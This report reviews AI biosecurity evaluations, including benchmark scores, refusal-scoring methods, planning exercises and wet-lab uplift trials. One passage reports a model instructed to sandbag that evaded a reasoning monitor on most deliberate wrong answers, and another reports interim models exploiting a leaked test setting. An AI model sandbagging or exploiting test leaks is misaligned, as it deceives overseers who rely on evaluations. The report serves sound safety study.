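### GPT-6.2 Astra's results

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. SecureBio had less than three weeks between receiving access on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods. It runs each model on the test at least ten times because a model's answers to the same question can vary.

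SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts the model at about 61% on the VCT, nearly three times the expert baseline. The version that took the test had its biological classifiers switched off. These are separate filters that normally block dangerous requests and answers. (SecureBio also found a weakness in an early version's trained refusals, which OpenAI corrected before release.)

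GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than the previous model, a gain of nine or ten questions on a test of some 300. Its four pre-release versions differed by about as much, scoring from about 59% to 62%. The longer trend is more convincing, since OpenAI's models had already risen from 43.8% for o3 in 2025 to 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio has also written an updated version, VCT-v2, which is more resistant to shortcuts. Shortcuts are ways to get the right answer without the knowledge a question is meant to test, such as noticing that true statements tend to be worded more carefully. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on this version too, and GPT-6 Astra had scored almost the same on both (57.8% and 57.7%). If shortcuts had inflated the original scores, one would expect lower scores on VCT-v2. The similar scores are therefore fairly good evidence that the models have the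 knowledge, provided the two versions are otherwise about equally difficult.

OpenAI's models have improved steadily on the VCT, but their results on SecureBio's other exams are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but its scores fell on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge. World-Class Biology scores had already fallen from 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio found no "distinct step change" in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities.

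Refusals might explain some of these changes. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, so models that refuse different questions are scored on slightly different sets of questions.

### What to do with the questions a model refuses

Suppose a model refuses to answer 20 of 100 questions, gets 48 right and 32 wrong. There are at least three defensible ways to report the result.

| Method | Score | Question it answers |
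|---|---|---|
| Correct answers as a share of questions answered | 48 ÷ 80 = 60% | How often is the model right when it does answer? |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | 48 ÷ 100 = 48% | How much correct help would a user of this version get? |
| Refusals counted as correct | 68 ÷ 100 = 68% | What is the most the model could have scored if it had answered everything? |

SecureBio uses the first method and calls the result a refusal-corrected score. The 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra is one such score. It estimates what the model knows, not how much help an ordinary user can get, because a user's requests also have to get past OpenAI's filters.

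The method assumes that a model would have done about as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, which is reasonable when it refuses few. In tests in April 2026, SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some tests but did better than nearly every other model on the rest. If a model refuses 90% of a test, its score is based on the other 10%, which is unlikely to be a random sample because models are trained to refuse the more hazardous questions.

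OpenAI uses the third method alongside the raw score to get a cautious upper limit. One of its tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra (a document describing the model's tests and safeguards), OpenAI reported a raw score of 63.3% on this test, which rose to 90% when refusals and evasive answers were counted as correct. The model therefore answered 38 questions correctly and avoided 16, so by SecureBio's method it would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86%. The raw score is below OpenAI's 80% threshold for concern on this test, but the other two scores are above it.

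A more direct solution is to test a version of the model without the trained refusals, which evaluators call "railfree" or "helpful-only". Developers sometimes give outside evaluators access to such versions. Evaluators then do not have to guess how the model would have answered the questions it refused, although the version they test differs slightly from the one the public will use.

### OpenAI's tests of help for beginners

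OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give beginners meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It suspects that a lack of laboratory skill, including tacit knowledge, is one of the main things holding beginners back, so it uses four troubleshooting exams as indicators. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results from September 2026.

| Exam | Questions | Threshold | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct |
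|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, rewritten for open-ended answers | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For the tacit knowledge exam, OpenAI scored the experts' most common answer to each question and used the total as the threshold. For the other three exams, it set the threshold at about the score needed to beat 80% of the experts who took the exam. The expert groups were small, with 36 people for the VCT, 19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. In a group of 12, the scores of the best two or three scientists largely determine the threshold, so choosing a different 12 could have moved it by several points.

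ProtocolQA is the exception among these tests, because GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold even with its refusals counted as correct. Its questions are about errors in common, published laboratory procedures, which should suit a model trained on the literature. Having to write out answers can't fully explain the low score, because TroubleshootingBench also requires written answers, and its procedures come from scientists' own unpublished practice. A result on one exam is therefore not enough to describe a model as "better than experts at troubleshooting".

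As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newer system card, notes that the model did slightly worse on the tests for the High level and slightly better overall on those for the next level up.

### Predicting experiments that nobody has published

The next level, "Critical", applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human help. The concern is whether the model can work out things not yet known, so an exam on known methods would not test this. OpenAI instead obtains laboratory data that scientists have collected but not published, and checks whether the model can predict the results.

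One of the tests for GPT-6 Astra used a well-studied, harmless human protein. A company had measured how 411 small changes to the protein affected its function. The model was given about half of the measurements and had to predict the rest. OpenAI scored the predictions by R², roughly the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol but below the threshold of 0.60. It was also below the threshold on the other three tests at this level.

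These results are somewhat reassuring, but the precise scores can make them seem more conclusive than they are. OpenAI set the threshold for the protein test after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls setting such thresholds difficult. No one has shown that a model scoring 0.60 would be dangerous or that one scoring 0.55 would not. The tasks are also stand-ins for broader work. Predicting how a change affects one familiar protein is a much narrower task than designing something new, but OpenAI argues that a model that does poorly at the first is unlikely to manage the second.

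OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, adds several newer tests. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picked out three that were not in the earlier cards he had read.

Bio-Probe tests how well a model can predict the results of experiments. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model that did this well could save researchers a lot of wasted work, whatever the purpose of their research. But the test uses a very small set of 21 unpublished results, which OpenAI collected from seven academics. If each result settled one yes-or-no hypothesis, random guessing would get at least 14 right about one time in ten.

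EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent a new computational method for a prediction problem in biology. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy and novelty separately. It reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. Novelty is much more a matter of opinion than accuracy, which is easy to check against held-out data, and a novel method can be useless.

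For the third test, Sequitur Research simulated a laboratory in software. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out genetic changes to three harmless organisms, then design checks on its own results, a job that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model operated simulated instruments, handled samples, interpreted data and recovered from mistakes, with no human guidance once a run had started. The test is closer to real work than any question set, but it assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, which few would-be attackers have, and a simulated experiment can go wrong only in ways that its programmers thought of. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

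OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas in a railfree version, using short, open-ended prompts like those an adversary without specialist knowledge might try. The experts reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. Two people's impressions are weak evidence, and the details are secret for good reason, but the finding fits the Critical-level scores for GPT-6 Astra. On this evidence, OpenAI's models are far better at explaining how established methods fail than at coming up with something new.

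### The UK institute's trend figures

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from many developers with its own private questions, so its results are a useful check on the companies' figures. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, was its first public overview and drew on two years of testing, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

Models first reached AISI's expert baseline for open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024. AISI found that by the time of the report they exceeded it by up to 60%, and were up to 90% better than experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. These percentages seem to be relative to the experts' scores. If so, a model 60% above the biology baseline of 38% would score about 61%.

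The baseline is a little unclear. AISI gave it as 38% for biology and 48% for chemistry, but also wrote that people with biology doctorates average 40–50% on the biology questions. The biology figures may differ because AISI's "experts" included people with equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy, who may know less about laboratory technique.

AISI has tested models on writing experimental protocols as well as answering questions. In late 2024 it saw the first models whose protocols experts judged accurate, and people have since shown that such protocols are feasible in a wet lab. This is better evidence of practical value than an exam score, though a protocol that works for a trained scientist may not work for a beginner.

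These figures are a year old, and several generations of models have come out since. AISI does not appear to have published a second edition. Its most recent posts on chemistry and biology, both dated 26 October 2026, are about whether removing hazardous data from training makes protein models safer and whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools. The best public series for current models is SecureBio's online dashboard, which covers nine companies and more than three years, with the same test settings for every model.

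### From a score to a risk

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has worked in or around biodefence for about 15 years, including several at Signature Science. In August 2026 he published a review of several hundred papers. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes the review's main subject as what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. There are many examples of this gap in the tests above.

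One problem with these tests is saturation, which occurs when models do so well that a test can no longer distinguish a better model from a worse one. OpenAI believes that its tacit knowledge exam may have reached this point and that TroubleshootingBench is close to it, and it is considering retiring both. Saturation matters because exams are better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. A model that can't answer basic troubleshooting questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through difficult work, but a high score doesn't show whether anyone could use the model's knowledge to do harm. Now that leading models pass most of these exams, the results are much less reassuring, and a rise from 58% to 61% changes the assessment of danger very little.

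Test leakage can make a score too high. Usually, questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model remembers the answer instead of working it out. This is why OpenAI pays for unpublished data. Clues can also leak from the test's own software. In one protein-binding test, since retired, the model had to pick which of five candidates would bind, without being told how many would. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had worked out that only one would, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. The finished GPT-6 Astra scored zero on this test, so the clue can't have helped it much, but nobody would have found the problem from the scores alone.

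A score can also be too low if the model doesn't try. OpenAI checked whether it could detect such deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, by instructing models to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, an automated monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is no evidence that GPT-6 Astra sandbags without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did. Mowshowitz raised the same worry about GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores. Trusting any of the low scores on Critical-level tests requires assuming, to some extent, that the model was trying.

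The tests also cover a narrow range of hazards. The VCT covers virology but not bacteria or toxins, and it deliberately omits the most hazardous virology. Chemistry gets the least attention, although AISI does ask chemistry questions. OpenAI gives biological and chemical risk a single rating but prioritizes biological tests, on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe, and uses those tests as indicators for both. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) similarly criticizes many life science evaluations for focusing on narrow domains or isolated skills.

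Exam questions are also easier than real troubleshooting because someone has already noticed that the experiment failed, decided which details matter and written them down clearly. A beginner might not get that far. SecureBio partly accepts this objection, but replies that tutorials, manuals and repeated questions to the same AI models can bring a beginner to the stage where expert advice is what they lack. That seems plausible for reading and planning, but it is less clear that a chatbot can help people who don't know they have made a mistake.

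OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced a benchmark that partly addresses this, although the agent still receives data that somebody else produced. The benchmark has 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that scientists usually leave out of published papers.

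None of these exams involves physical work, and a model that can explain why a procedure fails can't give a beginner the manual skill to carry it out. The novices in the Active Site trial did no better on the core laboratory tasks with language models than with only the internet. Working scientists were also slow to use the models. After finishing the VCT, some of the virologists told SecureBio that a model as good as they were would greatly speed up their research. Such models already existed, but when SecureBio asked, all of these virologists said they didn't use language models in their work.

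## Planning exercises with people, on paper and on screen

Planning exercises measure what people can do with an AI model's help. A model's exam score doesn't measure this, because a person using the model may ask the wrong question, distrust a right answer or give up after an hour. Organisers give volunteers a problem that takes hours or weeks, let some of them use an AI model while others have only the internet, and compare the written plans, answers or code that the groups hand in. Nobody handles any materials, so organisers can set problems that would be too dangerous for a laboratory.

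Organisers usually assign people to the groups at random. If volunteers could choose, the most technical ones might all pick the model, and organisers couldn't tell whether it had raised their scores. Organisers mark tasks with known answers against a key. Plans have no key, so experts score them with a rubric, a list of what a workable plan should contain, ideally without knowing which group wrote each plan.

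Keeping the internet-only group from using AI has become difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of this kind, notes that search engines now include AI, and that participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours or pick up tips from someone in the AI group. This exposes the comparison group to some of the treatment, which tends to make uplift look smaller than it is.

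### RAND's teams and the models of 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND report, describes the best-known early exercise, which used models that are now several generations old. Twelve teams of three researchers played violent groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The suggested mix for a team was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models, so the members were not beginners.

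Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored each plan alone, met for two days to hear the harshest and most generous graders explain themselves, and then scored again. RAND combined the two kinds of rating into one:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The formula penalises a plan that scores very low on one of the two criteria. A plan rated 8 on one and 2 on the other gets 4, where an ordinary average would give 5.

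Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.22 points about 64% of the time (p = 0.64).

The models may still have had an effect. With 12 teams, Mouton and colleagues could have detected a difference of about one point, and they estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. Their published statistics imply a 95% interval from roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so a modest benefit was still possible. They drew a stronger conclusion, that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. That conclusion is based on the low scores as well as the comparison, because no team, with or without a model, produced a satisfactory plan.

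Safeguards also affected the result. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary search. RAND therefore measured the help people got from models with safeguards, which may have been less than the same models could have given without them.

Team membership seemed to matter more than AI. Two extra teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last among the 15. Another extra team with extensive language model experience came first with a score of 5.24. However, only four experts graded its plan, and the plan did not go through the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's result to its careful reading of the academic literature rather than its skill with the model.

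OpenAI got a similar result in 2024 from a trial with 50 experts and 50 students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement compared with the internet.

### Later models, larger effects

By 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and those using the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. With groups that small, a couple of unusually good or bad participants could have changed either ratio a lot.

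The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides firmer evidence from a narrower task. Non-experts who used leading models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, well above 1, which would mean no effect.

In April 2026 Anthropic included two further trials in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, one on writing a virology protocol and the other on a catastrophic scenario. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of that assessment, reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview, the newest of the three, did best, but Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, which suggests some noise, or that a newer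 model isn't always more useful for this task.

Exercises with beginners are now less informative for Anthropic than they were. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, notes that the company already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use known weapons. The company therefore focused its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on whether the model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work, which a trial with beginners cannot test.

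### Beginners on eight sets of biology tasks

The fullest published account of beginners working on screen is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from SecureBio and Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and used eight task sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test and three of SecureBio's other exams.

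Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program. They did the coding and multi-step tasks, usually one each, and the organisers randomly assigned them to work either with or without models. Only this larger group was in a randomised trial. The results on six of the eight task sets come from the group of ten.

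Time limits ranged from 90 minutes per question on four of the exams to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants in the AI condition could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those in the other condition could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. Everyone recorded a best guess and a confidence level every half hour.

Beginners with models were reported to be 4.16 times "more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates. After statistical adjustment, accuracy without models was about 5%, which is odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22 and an accuracy of about 18%, close to the reported "over 17%". Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with models. At the ends of the interval, accuracy with models would be about 12% or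 27%. The effect is large by any of these measures, but beginners with models still got most answers wrong.

Beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. They scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for beginners without models. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test they scored 41.3%, against 31.0% for experts and 10.4% for beginners without models. Experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for beginners with models. The comparison favours the beginners, who had up to 90 minutes per question on these three exams, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes and no language model. The beginners' higher scores therefore do not show that a model makes a beginner as capable as a specialist.

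Models made no measurable difference on the 13-hour virology task, where beginners scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had less to add because the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants only had to read it, not find it. If so, much of the models' value on other tasks comes from finding the right source. This explanation is plausible but untested, and part of the instructions for the virology task was missing.

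Beginners with models improved on most task sets as they kept working, while those without models stayed at roughly the same level. A test that asks a model a single question cannot measure this improvement.

### When the model does better alone

On many of the tasks, the models scored higher without a beginner than with one.

| Task set | Beginners with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
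| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert knowledge | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people got less out of the models than they could have. Most participants (83%) tried to verify what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. A beginner who can't judge an answer may well replace a right one with a wrong one. In this study, participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better.

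Beginners did better on Humanity's Last Exam, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that human input helps on less structured problems. The result may instead reflect access to the questions online. A few participants found questions from the exam posted in full, and the organisers stopped collecting data on it early.

The pattern also shows a limit of using exams to measure uplift. Anyone who copied the best model's answer every time would have matched its score without understanding the subject. A high score in the AI condition is therefore partly the model's own result, lowered by users who departed from its answers. It does not show that users learned anything they could apply when circumstances change. However, people may get better at using these tools, so measured uplift could rise even if the models stayed the same.

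The paper's evidence about safeguards is weaker than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information, but the study actually found that 89.6% gave no sign of such difficulty in their written responses. An AI system coded these responses, and it also applied the label "LLM refusal" to 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who weren't supposed to be using a model. The models date from 2025, so the figure is little evidence about current safeguards.

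### How far graders can disagree

Zhang and colleagues could mark most answers against a key, but plans have to be judged by experts, who can disagree widely. RAND's eight graders mostly agreed from the start, while a much larger exercise by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights found wide gaps between the judgments of different professions.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes an exercise with 527 participants, most of whom had some college-level coursework in a relevant science but no degree in it. They wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group planned for six hours with a search engine, a second planned with a pre-release model, and a third planned without the model and then spent four hours revising with it. At least two technical experts and two security experts graded each plan. Staff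 removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" to keep the graders from guessing which group a plan came from.

The organisers defined material uplift in advance as a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scoring scale, both in writing plans and in revising them. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The developer then added targeted training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested. Biology gave the least cause for concern.

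The reassuring result for biology depended on which graders the organisers used. On a separate measure of reliability, technical experts put the average chance that a model-assisted biology plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%, while security experts reading the same plans put it at 19.6%. The threshold was 4%, and biology passed because the organisers used the technical experts' average. That choice is defensible, since technical experts are probably better judges of whether the science would work, but with a sevenfold disagreement the absolute numbers mean little. Comparing groups graded by the same people is safer, because a harsh grader will be harsh to both groups.

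Even that comparison can be misleading if AI changes how an answer looks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, responses written with models were about 38 words longer on average and more often set out as step-by-step lists. A grader could mistake tidy formatting for better content, or work out which group had written the plan. The UK AI Security Institute partly checked its own scoring of protocols written by models by having selected ones carried out in a real laboratory, to see whether the scores matched what was feasible.

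### Beam against a model already available

Reflection, the company that makes Beam, ran a much smaller trial to support a release decision. The trial was part of its marginal-risk comparison of Beam with Kimi K3. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an exercise in which ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. None had a scientific or technical education, or any education beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a plan for one scenario, relying only on their assigned model. Nemesys Insights worked with outside specialists to build a rubric of 14 weighted items, and one expert used it to grade the plans.

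The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group 6.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection describes the result as a "slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam, which is a lot to conclude from one participant. It also concludes that neither model gives beginners material uplift. The trial can't support that because it had no internet-only group, so it didn't measure either model's uplift over ordinary resources. The low scores do suggest that most beginners would make little progress in five hours. But the concern is that a rare beginner could succeed, and ten participants are too few to rule out that possibility. Even if 26% of all such beginners could produce a high-scoring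 plan, a random group of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Beam's low scores may also be due more to refusals than to a lack of knowledge. The two models scored almost the same on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (61% for Beam and 60% for Kimi K3), but Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests in another test, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. Refusals are a less dependable barrier in an open-weight model because users can modify it. Reflection treats the trial as one piece of evidence alongside exams and tests of refusals, which is about as much weight as it should be given.

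### Plans that nobody carries out

These exercises score plans that nobody has tried to carry out. Graders can spot a missing step, but they can only guess whether the planner would notice a failed step or have the manual skill to fix it. People may also misjudge their own readiness. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners who said they were 100% confident scored about 45% on average with models and about 35% without them, so those with models were better calibrated but still overconfident.

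A confident mistake that would lose a mark on screen can waste weeks of work or injure someone in a laboratory. Models from mid-2025, the same period as those Zhang and colleagues used, did not significantly improve beginners' success in the 153-person laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests, based on the contrast between the two studies, that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

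## Trials with beginners in real laboratories

In a laboratory trial, each volunteer hands in a physical sample that passes or fails a test, however good the plan was. Such trials are the most direct public evidence on whether a chatbot can make up for a beginner's lack of tacit knowledge. They are rare because they need a working laboratory, ethical approval and a lot of people's time. Two have detailed public write-ups, one with ten beginners and one with 153.

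### The Los Alamos pilot

In 2024, Los Alamos announced a laboratory study of ChatGPT-4o that would include both experts and beginners. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, reported a pilot with only beginners. In early runs, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that took visual and spoken input and replied aloud. They found it distracting and mostly went back to written instructions. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The researchers switched to the text-based o1 model, which seemed to solve these problems, although some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

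The final study had ten participants, all Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The researchers randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet and five to use only the internet. Everyone had the same equipment and assignment, a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria in which each day's work depended on the previous day's. Participants who failed could try once more. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt, so the results are for beginners with a little expert help.

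On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. Five of the six failures happened on the second day.

Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups, shows how easily chance could produce this gap. If AI made no difference, the same four people would have finished whichever group they were in. There are 210 ways to pick four finishers from ten people, and the finishers divide between the groups as follows.

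| Finishers with AI | Finishers without AI | Number of ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 23.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 23.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 2.4% |

The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. This includes every split except the even one, so p = 110 ÷ 210, or about 0.52. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear in slightly more than half of such trials.

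The pilot was unlikely to produce a statistically significant result. With five people in each group, p falls below 0.05 only if at least four more people finish in one group than in the other. Even if the true success rates were 60% with AI and 20% without, a difference that large would occur in only about one trial in seven.

The paper's figures across two attempts are inconsistent. According to the text, one person in the internet group finished on the first attempt and one more on the second, but it gives the total as three of five. The table of individual results accounts for the difference, since three people in that group completed all the steps but the final laboratory analysis found the intended product in only two of their samples. In the AI group, four people completed the steps and three had the product.

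One of the three people with AI who finished on the first attempt also had no detectable product. The paper defines success as detecting the product. By that definition, two people with AI and one without it succeeded on the first attempt, and after both attempts the totals were three and two. The researchers describe their results as "consistent with" uplift, which is true, but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

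### Five criteria for a good task

The pilot's main purpose was to learn how to run such a study, and much of the paper is about choosing a task. The Los Alamos researchers want a task to meet five criteria, which they list in order of importance:

- It is safe for participants and observers. It uses no hazardous materials, and no probable mistake can create any.
- It is resolving, meaning that few or no people in the comparison group can complete it.
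- It is representative of a procedure that someone would use under a reasonable threat model.
- It is segmented into independent parts, so people who fail one part can still attempt the next.
- It is objective, in that the outcomes depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement.

The researchers' own task did poorly on the second criterion, because most of the internet group eventually completed the steps. If people can already do a task without AI, there is little room for AI to improve their results. The researchers add that the help they gave makes it hard to tell how difficult the task was.

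### How Active Site ran its trial

The much larger trial by Active Site had the opposite problem, because hardly anyone in either group finished. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 39 four-hour sessions totalled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

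Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together they stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a measurement of RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods, equipment and supplies to use. The organisers chose unrelated, low-risk materials for the different tasks so that the results would not combine into anything dangerous.

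All participants had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician assigned them to groups at random. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on these participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

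The scientists who tested the samples did not know which participants had a chatbot, although the participants themselves did. Each participant had a code and a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf". Two coordinators who took no part in the marking collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples. Without these precautions, a marker who expected AI to help might have been more generous with a borderline sample from the AI group.

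Hong and colleagues publicly registered the design and main outcome before the trial began, so they could not choose the most favourable comparison afterwards and present it as the main result. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before anyone could see which group had done better. They also made some changes, including lowering the pass mark for virus production after the trial because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They were still blinded at that point, so they couldn't have known which group the lower mark would favour.

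Two philanthropic funders and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models the trial tested, paid for the trial. The Forum also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. According to the paper, funders had no authority over the design, and the trial's registration and blinding make it much harder for anyone to steer the result.

### Four successes against five

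Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had registered a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if the models had no effect, a result at least this favorable to the AI group would occur by chance about three times in four.

The table adds the success rates for single tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

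| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random sample, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks.

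The success rates also show that individual ability mattered a lot. If success on one core task were unrelated to success on another, multiplying the rates together would give the share who completed all three, about 2% with AI and 1% without. The real shares were much higher, partly because people had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production, but the successes also seem to have gone to the same few capable people. Five beginners completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without any AI, which may be the most striking result for a threat model, although they worked in a fully equipped laboratory that someone else had paid for.

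### How large an effect the trial could have missed

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting that difference, and they had enough. But the tasks were much harder than their pilot runs had suggested, and so few people completed them that the trial lost most of its power.

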